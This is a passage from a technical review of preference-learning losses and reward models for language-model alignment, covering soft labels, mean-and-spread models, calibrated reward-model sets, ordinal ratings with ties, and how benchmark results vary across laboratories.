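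These soft labels also came from one model, PaLM 2-L. Each label was the model's relative probability of answering "(1)" rather than "(2)" when shown both responses, averaged over both orders. A 75% label therefore measures the model's confidence, which may not match the share of people who would agree. PaLM 2-L also wrote one of the two responses in each new training pair and judged the results, so a loss could score higher by fitting that model's preferences more closely.

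### Separating quality from disagreement

A Bradley-Terry score gap mixes the size of a difference with the noise in judging it. Fang and colleagues try to separate the two with a reward model that predicts both an average worth and a spread for each response. If the noise is normal, the probability that a rater prefers A is

Φ(difference in average worth / combined spread)

For a three-to-one vote, the ratio of the gap to the combined spread must be 0.67. A gap of 0.67 with a spread of 1 gives that ratio, and so does a gap of 2 with a spread of 3, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale.

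Fang and colleagues add two coarse quality labels to each response, one for whether its worth is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that clears the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has an average worth of 1 and a spread of 1. If it clears the first only 69% of the time and the second still 50%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. They prove that two such thresholds are enough to determine both the average and the spread.

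Without extra labels from an AI judge, the two-number model did about as well as Bradley-Terry. With them, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to 80.4% for models trained on MultiPref, but accuracy on PPE-P fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The labels supplied information about quality that the baselines did not have, so the RewardBench gain may come from learning the AI's judgments rather than from modelling disagreement.

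In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train several reward models instead of one. They call the set calibrated if, for any two responses A and B, the share of reward models that score A higher matches the share of raters who prefer A. Four equally weighted reward models would match a three-to-one vote for A if three scored A higher and one scored B higher. They train each new reward model to correct the errors that the existing set still makes. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which label, and they prove that a small set can come close to matching every vote share.

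In their experiments, these sets of reward models matched the votes better than the best single ranking could. This is a weak test, since a single ranking predicts 100% or 0% for every pair, while a Bradley-Terry margin of 1.1 would predict the 75%. The main difference is in the next step, where a developer can train a separate language model on each reward model and offer users several answers, whereas training on one score tends to favour the majority's answer. But the method counts an annotator's mistake as a viewpoint, just as the vote share does, and many different populations of annotators would produce the same votes.

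### Strength ratings and ties

Raters often say how much better a response is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, point out that developers usually handle these ratings with numbers chosen by hand. The Llama 2 team tried subtracting 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the margin, depending on the rating, before applying the logistic loss. A "significantly better" pair with a margin of 3 then gets the same push as a "negligibly better" pair with a margin of 0. The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, which is the same as repeating the stronger pairs, so a mistake on a pair weighted 3 has three times the effect. Others turn the ratings into soft labels such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which set target margins of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

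Afsharrad and colleagues replace these choices with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model learns thresholds that divide the margins into bands, one for each rating, with a band around zero for ties. The probability of a rating is

σ(upper threshold − h) − σ(lower threshold − h)

and the loss is its negative logarithm. For example, take thresholds of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2:

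| Rating | Probability at h = 1 | Best margin for this rating | Pull at h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 26.9% | No limit | 0.12 upwards |
| A slightly better | 35.4% | 1.25 | 0.85 downwards |
| Tie | 19.5% | 0 | 0.96 downwards |
| B slightly better | 13.5% | −1.25 | 0.99 downwards |
| B much better | 4.7% | No limit | 1.00 downwards |

Under this loss, a tie at a margin of 4 in favor of A reduces that margin almost as strongly as a vote for B. Teams that discard ties lose this evidence that a margin is too large. But the loss makes no allowance for slips, so a rater who picks the wrong end of the scale on a clear pair has nearly the maximum effect.

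On benchmarks of chat, reasoning and safety, models trained with learned thresholds did as well as or better than those trained with hand-chosen numbers. They also predicted the rating to within one level about 85% of the time on new pairs, though this test is lenient because it counts a tie as correct when the rater had a slight preference. The method uses one set of thresholds for all raters, although people differ in how readily they declare a tie, as the experts who judged aesthetic quality did.

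### What else changes with the loss

Results from different laboratories vary by more than most of the gains above. Kim et al. and Cao et al. both report AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3 8B trained on the same preference dataset. DPO scores 48.2% in one table and 40.8% in the other, and SimPO scores 53.7% and 44.5%. The 7.4-point gap between the DPO scores is larger than any improvement from RE-PO or the scaled Basu loss on this benchmark.

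Even when one laboratory runs all the tests, changing the loss usually changes the size of the training steps. Kim and colleagues tested an unscaled Basu loss, which differs from the scaled one only by a constant factor at any given λ. The model trained with the unscaled loss won 51.0% of the dialogue comparisons, against 57.0% for the scaled version. Unless the two runs used different values of λ, the six-point difference comes from step size or chance, because a constant factor doesn't change how much weight the loss gives each label relative to the others.

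Controlling for response length can change which loss scores higher. In Cao and colleagues' Llama results, IPO leads DPO by 2.8 points with length control and trails by 1.3 without it. In Kim and colleagues' table, DPO leads IPO by 1.4 points with length control and by 5.1 without it, but IPO leads by 1.4 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge may also share the biases of whoever labelled the training data. If both favour confident, heavily formatted answers, a loss that discounts dissenting labels will look robust because the model trained with it learns that preference more thoroughly. Changing the judge helps only if the new one has different biases.

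Researchers could test the assumptions about raters more directly with held-out votes than with win rates. They would first match the runs by how far each has moved from the reference model, then group pairs by the trained model's margin and compare the probability each loss implies with the share of new raters who agree. If a loss has the right noise model, its probabilities should match those shares at both large and small margins.
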